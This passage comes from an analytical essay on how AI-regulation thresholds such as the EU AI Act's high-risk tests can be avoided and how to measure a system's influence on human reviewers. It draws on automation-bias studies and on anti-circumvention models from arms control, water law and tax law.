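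This applies the court's point in SCHUFA to software design, and it closes the gap in New York's weighting test, where two scores weighted at 30 per cent can each fall outside the rule. The outcome is less clear when an employer connects modules from three vendors, none of whom intended the combination. Under Article 25 of the Act, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so the employer might become responsible for a product it thought it had only bought.

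The Commission also applies the threshold early in the hiring process. Software that writes a job description from qualifications set by a recruiter is exempt. If the software chooses the required qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because that choice affects who can succeed, even before anyone applies.

The draft doesn't always word the threshold the same way. A hiring tool is covered if it "appreciably influences" the process, and a tool for managing staff is covered if a manager "significantly relies" on it. Other passages use whether a system "meaningfully" affects selection or plays a "decisive role" as the test. A lawyer could argue that these are different degrees of influence. The worked examples probably give readers more certainty than this wording does.

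None of this is settled yet. The guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, according to the IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, but the Commission did not publish the draft until 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, the May draft still appears to be the latest text. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The high-risk duties for listed uses start on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

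### Self-assessment with a record

The company that makes a system decides whether that system is exempt. National authorities may never check that decision, but they can demand the company's written assessment, re-examine the classification and fine the company if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

Exemption claims are still easier for outsiders to check under the EU arrangement than under New York's. A New York employer that decides it is outside the law leaves no record, whereas a company that claims an Article 6(3) exemption must register its system in the EU database, where a journalist or a rival can find it and question the claim. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this registration requirement. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept it in a shorter form and left the four exemptions unchanged.

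However, a company that never considers its product to be on the high-risk list does not have to register. The next obvious way to avoid the rule is therefore through the product's stated purpose. The European Commission would judge that purpose from the instructions, advertising and technical documents together. Excluding hiring in the terms of service would not help a vendor whose sales material shows the product ranking applicants. A general-purpose assistant presented as suitable for everything would also count as intended for high-risk uses unless its maker consistently excluded them.

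### Lawful conduct that defeats the Act's purpose

Yew and colleagues tried to predict such moves by searching the AI Act for weaknesses before others exploit them, as security researchers do with software. They use the term "avoision" for conduct between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. To count as avoision, conduct must comply with the letter of the Act, go against its intent and benefit the company, for example by saving it money. They sort avoision into three tiers.

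| Tier | What the company tries to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Stay outside the Act altogether | Put a human reviewer or ordinary software between the AI and the result |
| Exemptions | Fit into a carve-out | Present commercial work as research; release a model as "open source" without the parts others need to use it |
| Categories | Land in a class with lighter duties | Present a tool for schools as a general-purpose model; describe its intended use very narrowly |

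Companies have a large incentive to look for cheaper ways to meet the wording of a rule. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 per cent to development costs, while the heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue. Companies in other industries have found such workarounds. After the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to produce plants with similar qualities that were not technically genetically modified.

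The "human veneer" is the workaround most relevant to an influence threshold. The EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy. A company could add a person who formally makes each decision, then argue that its software has no autonomy, and so is not an AI system, because it only gives advice that the person may ignore. The risk would barely change, because people tend to rely too much on such advice and repeat its errors. In another version, the software runs outside the EU, a person there reads its output, and only that person's decision reaches someone in the EU.

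The first argument looks weak, because the Act's definition expressly includes systems that generate "recommendations", which people can usually ignore. Yew and colleagues recommended that lawmakers make clear that such arrangements remain covered. A year later, the Commission's draft did much of this for the high-risk list by making human involvement irrelevant to the classification. The offshore version is more plausible, because the Act covers foreign companies when someone uses their system's output in the EU, and a court would have to decide whether a human's decision counts as the system's output.

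Applying ordinary software to an AI model's output can also create a loophole. A company can have an AI model turn each CV into a few numbers and then apply a fixed formula written by its staff. The formula alone is not AI, so it makes sense to treat the model and the formula as one system. The Commission's approach to linked modules suggests this, although its draft describes combinations of AI systems, not AI with conventional code.

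Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they found little documented avoidance of the Act, which was still new, and relied partly on parallels from other fields. No court had interpreted the Act, and some of the avoidance strategies they describe may fail when one does. They also accept that loopholes are probably inherent in written law and sometimes produce useful innovation. Their taxonomy lists places to check but doesn't show how often companies avoid the Act.

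### The CV ranker under each threshold

The table applies each threshold to the four uses of the ranker. The second column applies a literal reading of "solely", and the third column applies the test from SCHUFA. In the third row, two other criteria count for 35 per cent each.

| Use | "Solely" | "Draws strongly" | New York City | Colorado, 2024 text | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone below 60 unseen | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | High-risk |
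| Recruiter glances and invites the top ten | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | High-risk |
| Recruiter reads every CV; score counts for 30 per cent | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered | High-risk |
| Files CVs without scoring | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered | Exempt |

The EU column is the same in the first three rows because the Act classifies the product by its purpose before anyone uses it, while the New York column depends on how each employer uses the product. An employer could move from the second row to the third by changing a number in a spreadsheet, without anyone outside the company knowing.

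A nominal human reviewer does most to help a company avoid the rule if the test is "solely". It doesn't help at all under the EU Act if the product ranks applicants. Under "draws strongly" and the New York test, it helps only if an inspector can't establish how much the review changes outcomes. Inspectors need logs or experiments to establish that.

### Does a low threshold cover everything?

One objection to a low threshold is that even ordinary office tools influence decisions. A recruiter's calendar affects who gets the Monday interview slot, and a spreadsheet that adds up interview marks determines the order of the candidates. If any influence is enough, the rule covers both. Companies would then either fill in forms for such tools or ignore the rule, and inspectors would waste time checking them.

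Colorado's legislature tried to address this by listing technologies that did not count as high-risk, including calculators and spreadsheets. It then cancelled the exemption for any of them that made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. This exception largely undid the exemption, because people would only worry about spreadsheets that affect decisions.

The EU Act relies on several limits at once. Its definition leaves out software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so the spreadsheet that adds up marks is not covered. Its list names particular uses, and software that job seekers use to improve their own CVs is not among them. The European Commission also gives examples of hiring software that would not be covered, including programs that schedule interviews, check an applicant's professional licence against an official register or file CVs in a database.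 A low threshold is workable if the rule has a narrow purpose and names common exceptions.

If the Act leaves out rule-based software, though, a company could replace its CV ranker with a points table, like the police agency with its points spreadsheet, and would no longer be covered. Yew and colleagues mention a proposal to turn the law into an "Algorithms Act" or "Software Act" that would cover such tables, but think it may lack public support. Whether this gap matters depends, again, on the drafter's purpose, since a points table is easier to check than an AI but may be cruder.

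The threshold should also depend on the consequences of crossing it. A system that the EU wrongly classes as high-risk remains legal, so the mistake means extra expense and paperwork for its maker, whereas the same mistake under a ban takes a useful tool away. "Materially influencing" is therefore a reasonable trigger for audits and notices but could be too broad for a prohibition, unless the drafter adds exceptions as specific as the Commission's.

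In its examples, the Commission avoids much of the difficulty by classifying systems mainly by the type of output they produce instead of measuring their influence. Scores, rankings, recommendations and labels such as "low fit" bring a system under the rule, while file conversion and appointment times do not. An inspector can check the type of output by examining the product. A drafter could write: "This rule covers any system that scores, ranks, filters or recommends individual people for the decision, whatever weight its user gives to the output. Anyone who claims an exemption must publish which one and why."

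That clause would cover the CV ranker in its first three uses and the sergeant's arrest list, but it would still miss some influence. If the filing program misreads an applicant's degree and leaves the field blank, a recruiter who searches the database for engineers will never see her CV. The program has determined the outcome for that applicant, but it has not evaluated anyone, and the Commission would exempt it.

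## Measuring how much a system influences a human decision

Any rule that uses a threshold such as "draws strongly", or exempts a system because a human reviews its output, requires someone to measure influence. Sorting systems by their type of output avoids this requirement. The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, is the easiest figure for an agency to supply, but it is a poor guide to influence.

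### A testable definition

One workable definition compares what people do when the system gives them opposite answers. A tester takes a fixed set of cases, decides by coin toss what the system will recommend in each, and calculates

*I = P(human acts | system says act) − P(human acts | system says do not act)*

An *I* of 0 means the system's output makes no difference, and an *I* of 1 means the human always follows it. If a reviewer acts in 92 per cent of cases where the system recommends acting and in 8 per cent of cases where it recommends not acting, *I* is 0.84.

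The coin toss is necessary because a good system mostly outputs "act" in cases where a sensible person would act anyway. Without the coin toss, the formula would count that agreement as influence.

The override rate has the same flaw. Suppose half of the cases call for action, and two reviewers each reject 8 per cent of a system's recommendations. The first barely looks at the files and rejects a few at random. The second studies every file and always reaches the right answer, and the system is right 92 per cent of the time.

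| | Passive reviewer | Attentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate in normal work | 8% | 8% |
| Acts when a coin toss makes the system say "act" | 92% | 50% |
| Acts when a coin toss makes it say "do not act" | 8% | 50% |
| Influence | 0.84 | 0 |

The attentive reviewer acts in the half of the cases that call for action, whatever the system recommends. An inspector who knew only the override rate could not tell the two reviewers apart.

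A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how large the error can be. Soon after an arrest there, a judge decides whether to release the person or demand cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the person's risk from age and criminal history, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge saw the recommendation in a random half of the trial's 1,891 cases. In that half, the judge demanded bail in 52 per cent of the cases where the tool recommended it and in 11 per cent of those where it recommended release. Reading this gap of about 40 points as an influence of 0.4 would overstate the tool's effect, because the gap was already 28 points in the half where the judge never saw the recommendation. The judge's decisions and the tool's recommendations were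 based on many of the same facts. Showing the recommendation added only about 12 points.

Those 12 points are not quite *I*, because the researchers randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation, not its content. No court would let researchers randomly assign whether a file describes someone as dangerous.

Laboratory studies often use a related measure. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person adopts the AI's answer when it differs from her own. Under simple conditions this equals *I*. Let *h* be the share of cases in which a reviewer would act unaided, and *r* her reliance on the system. If she always keeps her answer when the system's answer matches it, she acts in *h + (1 − h) × r* of cases when the system recommends acting and in *h × (1 − r)* when it recommends not acting, so the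 difference, *I*, is *r*.

To measure reliance, a tester has to record a person's answer before showing them the AI's advice. Otherwise, according to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the tester can't separate reliance from what the person would have done anyway. Some researchers still measure only how often people agree with the AI. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias this way.

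The value of *I* can settle whether a rule covers a system, but whether a high value is welcome depends on how accurate the system is. Guo and colleagues cite many experiments in which people with an AI's help did worse than the AI alone, so more reliance would have improved the results. In Dane County, by contrast, the tool alone would have misclassified more people than the judge did, both for missed court dates and for new violent crime.

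### Selection

The formula covers only cases that reach the reviewer. Suppose software searches 10,000 records and shows a reviewer 50. She ignores its scores, reads all 50 files and picks ten. Among those 50, *I* is 0, even though the software excluded the other 9,950 records before she saw any.

An inspector can measure how much a system's filtering influences a reviewer's decision by mixing a random sample of the excluded records into the reviewer's queue without marking them. Suppose the system excluded 10,000 records and the reviewer chose 10 of the records it showed her. If she also picks 2 of 200 sampled records, roughly 100 of the excluded records would have passed her review. With so small a sample, the true number could be anywhere from about a dozen to 350, so the test needs a larger sample when good candidates are rare.

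*AllotNet* (2026) presents a model for allocating humanitarian aid. The system "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone on its own. This rule protects applicants only if staff reach the end of the queue. If they have time to review only 50 people, placing someone fifty-first amounts to rejecting them.

Selection can also change how many decisions people make. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, compares a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day, or more than 18,000 a year. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and he argues that limited capacity has been one of the things restraining armies. Even if officers checked every target carefully, with *I* close to 0 for each, the number of strikes could still rise. Shereshevsky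 presents this as a theoretical argument, not a finding. However, an organisation can easily check for this effect in its own records by comparing how many cases reached reviewers, and how many ended in action, before and after it adopted the system.

### Independent evidence

A reviewer also needs something to judge the output by. Suppose one person in 1,000 is a genuine threat, and a system detects 99 per cent of genuine threats but also flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Out of 100,000 people, it flags 99 of the 100 genuine threats and 999 of the other 99,900, so about 9 per cent of the people it flags are genuine threats.

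If a reviewer sees only the alerts, on average only 9 per cent of those she approves will be right, however many she approves. Rejecting half at random raises her override rate to 50 per cent and lowers *I*, but does not make her better at finding the genuine threats.

A second source changes this. Suppose she can consult records that the system did not use, and these confirm 90 per cent of the genuine threats and 5 per cent of the false ones. About 64 per cent of the alerts they confirm would then be genuine. This works only if the two sources go wrong for different reasons. Ground radars could help Petrov because they did not depend on the satellites, whereas a summary of the satellite data would have repeated the mistake.

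Guo and colleagues separate two problems that are easy to confuse. A person can rely on a system too much or too little overall, or can fail to tell its good advice from its bad. A simple measure of the second is

*D = P(reviewer rejects | system is wrong) − P(reviewer rejects | system is right)*

The passive reviewer in the table scores 0 because he rejects 8 per cent of both kinds, and the attentive one scores 1. The reviewer who sees only alerts will also score about 0, no matter how conscientious she is.

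### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, or trusting a machine over one's own judgment, varies widely between experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest measured effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

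Other studies find smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent in a pathology experiment. Time pressure did not make it more common, though there may have been too few cases to show a difference.

The bias seems to grow when checking is hard. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 difficult items, 76 of which the AI got wrong. People who saw the AI's answers adopted the wrong ones more often than not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took a little more effort.

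Participants in many such studies have no stake in the outcome. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. When experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent.

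Professional experience does not always protect people from biased AI advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between job or loan applicants in 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed in an earlier task. Some worked alone. Others saw advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, or from a "fair" one that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers warned the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but they followed its advice as readily as the other group followed the fair AI's. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, since participants could override it to suit their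 own preferences. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Military participants have been harder to sway. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet judged whether the aircraft in ten pictures were friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds per picture. In most rounds an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, right or wrong at random, and the cadet could change the answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022. Where the picture was clear enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and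 adjusting for age, skill and other differences, the estimates are 8 and 18 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training explains the gap, but they can't prove it. The cadets took part in 2025, so three more years of everyday AI use may also have contributed. Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to count everyone who kept their first answer, including those who had been right from the start.

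An Australian study gives a clearer case of people ignoring good advice. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed officer cadets video clips of a person approaching a soldier and asked them to shoot or hold fire. Some clips carried a correct AI-style label, some a wrong one and some none. The labels had no significant effect on 54 cadets, or on another 27 who saw blurred footage. Help would have been useful, because in wrongly labelled clips from one series the cadets made the right decision about 94 per cent of the time when the person held a rifle, but only 32 per cent of the time when the person held an oddly shaped camera. Correct labels made no significant difference there. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

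*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a much larger study by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, showed 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a real targeting support system. They approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky reports no sign of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study. The comparison doesn't show how often the personnel would have approved a strike without any recommendation, or whether they rejected the right strikes.

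Explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes raise trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Explanations that make officers more willing to accept software's advice could therefore raise *I* without raising *D*.

The best evidence on public officials at work comes from the courts. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial of the same PSA tool, covering 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The judges decided from paper files, without a hearing, and a random selection of the files included the tool's recommendation. Where the tool favoured release without cash bail, judges granted it in about 20 per cent of cases when they hadn't seen the recommendation and 28 per cent when they had. The tool had some influence, but judges still went against most of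 its recommendations for release. That doesn't show the judges were wrong, because nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if released.

These results vary too much for a drafter to assign one value of *I* to "human review". The tasks, the people and the evidence they can check all differ. A rule that depends on influence therefore has to require measuring it in the workplace where people use the system.

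### Tests in practice

Seeding errors is the method closest to the experiments. A tester slips wrong recommendations into the normal queue and counts how many the reviewers catch. The share they catch, *c*, determines how many people on a targeting list are wrongly condemned. About 100 seeded errors are enough to estimate *c* to within ten percentage points. With only 20, a reviewer who catches two could have a true catch rate anywhere from 1 to 32 per cent.

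The errors planted to test reviewers must resemble the ones the system makes, because reviewers who catch obvious errors, such as a woman on a list of male suspects, may still miss every man listed by mistake. The tester must also be able to stop a planted case before anyone acts on it. An employer can do that with an invented applicant, and an army can do it in a rehearsal. A court can instead withhold the system's recommendation in randomly chosen cases, as courts in Wisconsin and Utah have done.

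Another option is a blind second review, in which a colleague decides a sample of the same cases without seeing the system's output. If the first reviewers agree with the system much more often than the second reviewers, the difference is a rough sign of influence. This takes staff time but puts no false information into a file.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the recommendations that reviewers accepted, and asking reviewers for their reasons whether they agree or disagree. If a form requires an explanation only for overrides, agreeing is quicker. The same work advises that overriding a recommendation should not harm the careers of reviewers whose managers count cases per hour.

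Time per decision can rule out a genuine review but can't confirm one. If a file takes four minutes to read, someone who approves it in 20 seconds has not read it. Some officers reported times like that for Lavender, though Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong. Someone who takes ten minutes may have read the file twice or spent part of that time on something else.

Logs are more useful if they record what the reviewer had on screen as well as the recommendation, the decision and the time. Judges in Utah worked through an online system, and Imai and colleagues could obtain everything a judge had seen in each case, including the arresting officer's sworn account. Such a record lets an inspector check whether a reviewer had any evidence from outside the AI system and whether she opened it.

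One round of tests is not enough, because a system's influence can change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research which found that judges in Kentucky first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits. Influence could also grow if reviewers come to trust a system that is usually right.

### Limits of the tests

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle, as in the dispute over Lavender. Few armies would let an outsider insert false targets into their systems. A rule could give the logs to an inspector with security clearance and require the agency to publish only summary figures, such as the share of seeded errors caught, though the public would then have to trust the inspector.

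Rare errors are hard to study even with full access. Suppose a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and an analyst reviews 200 a week. She will see a wrong output about once every five weeks, so collecting 100 of them would take about ten years. If testers plant an error in one of every 50 cases, they can collect 100 in half a year, but she then meets errors about 20 times as often as usual, which may make her more alert. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that organisations use AI only where it performs very well, so its remaining errors are difficult to spot. For a decision that has never been made, such as a launch on a nuclear warning, there is no normal work to compare with a test.

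People may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. One reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post about the Israeli experiment, asked whether the personnel would have been as sceptical without the scrutiny. The catch rate from an announced test is therefore better treated as an upper limit. Testers can reduce the problem by telling reviewers to expect seeded errors but not when, although that warning may itself make reviewers more careful.

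Finally, agencies will learn to meet whatever number the rule sets. If it requires an override rate of at least 10 per cent, reviewers can strike off every tenth name. If it requires two minutes per case, they can leave each file open for two minutes. They can even lower *I* by ignoring the system at random. *D* is harder to fake, because reviewers can't reject wrong outputs more often than right ones without some way to tell them apart. But an agency could still raise *D* by planting obvious errors, so the rule should require someone outside the agency to choose the errors.

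## Writing clauses that reach substitutes: models from other fields of law

Tests of influence only help if the rule covers the system. The EU's clause on short delays in live identification and its draft rule on linked modules each close a workaround that was already foreseen. Drafters also have to deal with workarounds nobody has thought of yet. Arms control, environmental law and tax law have decades of experience with this, and four of their models define scope by purpose, capability or effect.

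### Permitted purposes: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Hague Declaration of 1899 banned projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it, a method the declaration's wording did not cover.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in "types and quantities" that fit that purpose. The definition does not depend on a delivery method or a list of poisons. A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

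The condition on types and quantities lets an inspector check a claimed purpose against physical evidence. A waterworks may hold tanks of chlorine, but an army depot with the same tanks and no water to treat would have to explain them. The convention also lists chemicals in schedules, but these only determine which chemicals are subject to verification measures, so a new poison is illegal as a weapon before anyone lists it.

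The definition has held up well. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that was not then on the schedules. The attack still broke the convention, and its members added Novichoks to the schedules the following year. OPCW investigators also concluded that Syria's air force had dropped chlorine, which is not on the schedules either. The wording did not prevent these attacks, but it meant that no government could argue that the chemicals were outside the ban.

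The main legal dispute was over the convention's exception for law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a fentanyl-type gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments disagreed for years about whether the exception allowed this. In 2021 the convention's members decided by vote that it does not allow the aerosol use of such drugs.

### Capability and testing: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

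The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited US and Soviet defences against long-range nuclear missiles, since a strong defence on one side would push the other to build more missiles. The limits would have achieved little if either side could have built missiles to shoot down bombers and later used them against warheads. Article VI therefore forbade the parties to give other missiles, launchers or radars the capability to counter strategic missiles, or to test them "in an ABM mode".

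Outsiders can often see a test of a capability, even though they can't see the capability itself. In *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the US delegation listed events that would count as tests, such as flying an interceptor against a target on a strategic missile's trajectory, or to an altitude that made no sense against aircraft. A separate ban on developing and testing space-based, sea-based, air-based and mobile land-based defences applied only once field testing began. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* explains that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could verify what the other did behind closed doors.

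New technology exposed a gap in Article II, which defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, explored weapons that were none of these, such as space-based lasers. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed such weapons to be developed and tested and restricted only their deployment. Until then the administration had told Congress that the ban on space-based systems covered them.

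On the traditional reading, "currently" showed that the list covered only the components in use at the time, so a laser that did an interceptor's job was also an ABM component. The broad reading relied on Agreed Statement D, under which the parties would discuss limits on any future systems based on "other physical principles". *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987) argues that this statement would be superfluous if the treaty already covered such systems. But the statement had a use on the traditional reading too. The ban on space-based and mobile systems did not apply to a fixed land-based laser, and Statement D prevented either side from deploying one until they had agreed on limits.

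The day after McFarlane's broadcast, Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty, called the legal question ambiguous in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*. He wrote that the United States had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems in 1972, but the Soviet Union had resisted and reluctantly accepted only a limit on deployment. He also pointed out that a narrow reading could hurt the United States, because its complaint about a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk depended on reading the treaty as a whole.

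In a second memorandum under the same title, from March 1987, Nitze examined a proposed test in space. Pentagon officials argued that the interceptor was exempt because it steered by infrared and ultraviolet sensors instead of radar. Nitze thought Washington would have to reject the same argument if the Soviets changed the final guidance of Galosh, their existing missile defence, and then ignored the treaty's limits on it. Software makes this kind of move much easier, since a vendor can replace one component and describe the whole product as new.

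Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the traditional reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993. By then another problem had arisen because the treaty never defined a strategic missile. The two sides had treated a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic in 1972, but China now had a regional missile that could reach 3,500 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* describes how the United States sought a dividing line that would let it build defences against regional missiles, while Russia feared that those defences could also stop its own missiles.

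| | First US proposal | Russian proposal | 1997 agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed of targets in tests | 5 km/s | 3 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Longest range of targets in tests | No limit | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Interceptor speed | No limit | 3 km/s | No limit, but only those up to 3 km/s are automatically exempt |

The *First Agreed Statement* (1997) of the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint committee, exempted slower interceptors if their tests stayed within agreed limits. Strategic missiles reportedly reach at least 7 km/s, so these limits left a margin. To prevent relabelling, any missile that a party had tested "even once" against a ballistic target counted as an interceptor in all its launches. The *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) applied the same test limits to faster interceptors but otherwise left each country to judge its own compliance. It also banned space-based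 interceptors and space-based components "capable of substituting" for them. According to Nitze, the United States had tried and failed in 1972 to ban substitutes for the treaty's listed components.

The numbers were much easier to check than the word "component", which the Federation of American Scientists had criticised in 1987 as too imprecise. The Federation suggested that inspectors could measure whether a laser's mirror was wider than two metres. But the 1997 numbers also suited weapons the United States already planned. Its army's THAAD interceptor reportedly flew at about 2.8 km/s, just under the threshold for automatic exemption. Russia had argued that a defence could threaten its missiles without being tested against them, and limits on tests did not resolve that objection.

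The 1997 agreements never took effect. The United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave the treaty and did so six months later, because it wanted the nationwide defence that the treaty prohibited. Better wording could not have saved the treaty once one party rejected its purpose. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), an advocacy group, credits the treaty with contributing to stability and helping make nuclear reductions possible while it was in force.

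### The same result: "functional equivalent" in water law

The US Clean Water Act requires a permit to add pollutants to navigable waters from a "point source", such as a pipe or a well. Maui County in Hawaii pumped treated sewage down wells, and the sewage travelled about half a mile through groundwater to the Pacific. The county argued that it needed no permit because the groundwater, not the wells, carried the pollution to the ocean.

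The U.S. Supreme Court (2020) rejected that argument because a pipe's owner could then avoid the law by moving the pipe back a few yards. It also rejected a lower court's test, which required a permit whenever the pollution was "fairly traceable" to a point source. That test could cover pollutants that travel on a bird's feathers or take a century to reach a river. The Court instead required a permit for the "functional equivalent of a direct discharge", meaning a discharge that reaches the same result "through roughly similar means".

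It listed seven factors that might matter and said time and distance would usually matter most. The right-hand column gives a possible meaning of each factor for software that informs a human decision.

| Factor in the ruling | Possible counterpart in a decision chain |
|---|---|
| Transit time | Time between the software's output and the action |
| Distance travelled | Number of steps between them |
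| Material the pollutant passes through | Who handles the output on the way, and with what training |
| Dilution or chemical change | How much independent evidence people add |
| Amount arriving, relative to the amount released | Share of recommendations that end in action |
| Manner or area of entry | Whether the output arrives as a ranked list or as one line in a thick file |
| How far the pollution keeps its identity | How closely the final decision matches the recommendation |

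The police agency's arrest list would easily meet this test. The sergeant adds no evidence, and officers act on the list the same morning by arresting the ten people at the top.

Lower courts have relied mostly on time and distance. When the Maui case returned to Hawaii, some of the sewage was reaching the ocean in 84 days and much of it within 400. The judge required a permit even though the ground had diluted and chemically changed the sewage. A court in Massachusetts required no permit for nitrogen that travelled a similar distance, about 1.5 miles, over 21 years, though it conceded that other factors might favour one. A court in Alabama found enough evidence of a functional equivalent where polluted water from an old mine reached a river in as little as a day and a half.

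*Stone v. High Mountain Mining Company* (Tymkovich, 2024) shows that a judgment can be reversed when the evidence is thin. A Colorado gold mine's settling ponds lay 70 to 90 feet from a river, and an expert calculated that seepage would reach it in about two days. The trial judge found a violation and imposed a $500,000 penalty. The appeals court reversed the judgment and sent the case back, noting that the judge had made almost no findings on dilution or on how much pollution reached the river, and that levels of the main pollutants were similar upstream and downstream of the mine. It also faulted the judge for effectively requiring the company to disprove the violation.

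Alito warned in his dissent in *County of Maui v. Hawaii Wildlife Fund* that the test "provides no clear guidance" and invites inconsistent results. The Colorado case supports him, and so does the Environmental Protection Agency's record. EPA withdrew the previous administration's guidance because it had added a factor that could reduce the number of permits, and EPA's *NPDES Permits for Certain Point Source Discharges of Pollutants* still listed the replacement as a draft in October 2025. But the outcomes are less arbitrary than Alito feared, since courts have treated travel times of days and months differently from decades. Moving a pipe back a few yards is no longer a reliable way to avoid needing a permit.

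### Substance over form: anti-abuse rules in tax law

Tax authorities deal with people whose job is to find workarounds. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted shares that her company owned without paying tax on a dividend. She created a second company, moved the shares into it as part of a "reorganisation" and dissolved it within days. She received the shares, sold them at once and reported a capital gain. Each step fitted the wording of the statute, but in 1935 the US Supreme Court ruled against her because the new company had no business purpose and the transaction was not what the statute meant by a reorganisation.

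Many countries have since adopted general anti-abuse rules. Under a 2010 US law, where economic substance is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's position apart from the tax saved, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose besides saving tax. A taxpayer who fails the test owes a penalty of 20 per cent of the underpaid tax, or 40 per cent if they did not disclose the relevant facts. Britain's 2013 rule applies to arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". An independent panel gives an opinion before the tax authority makes its final decision.

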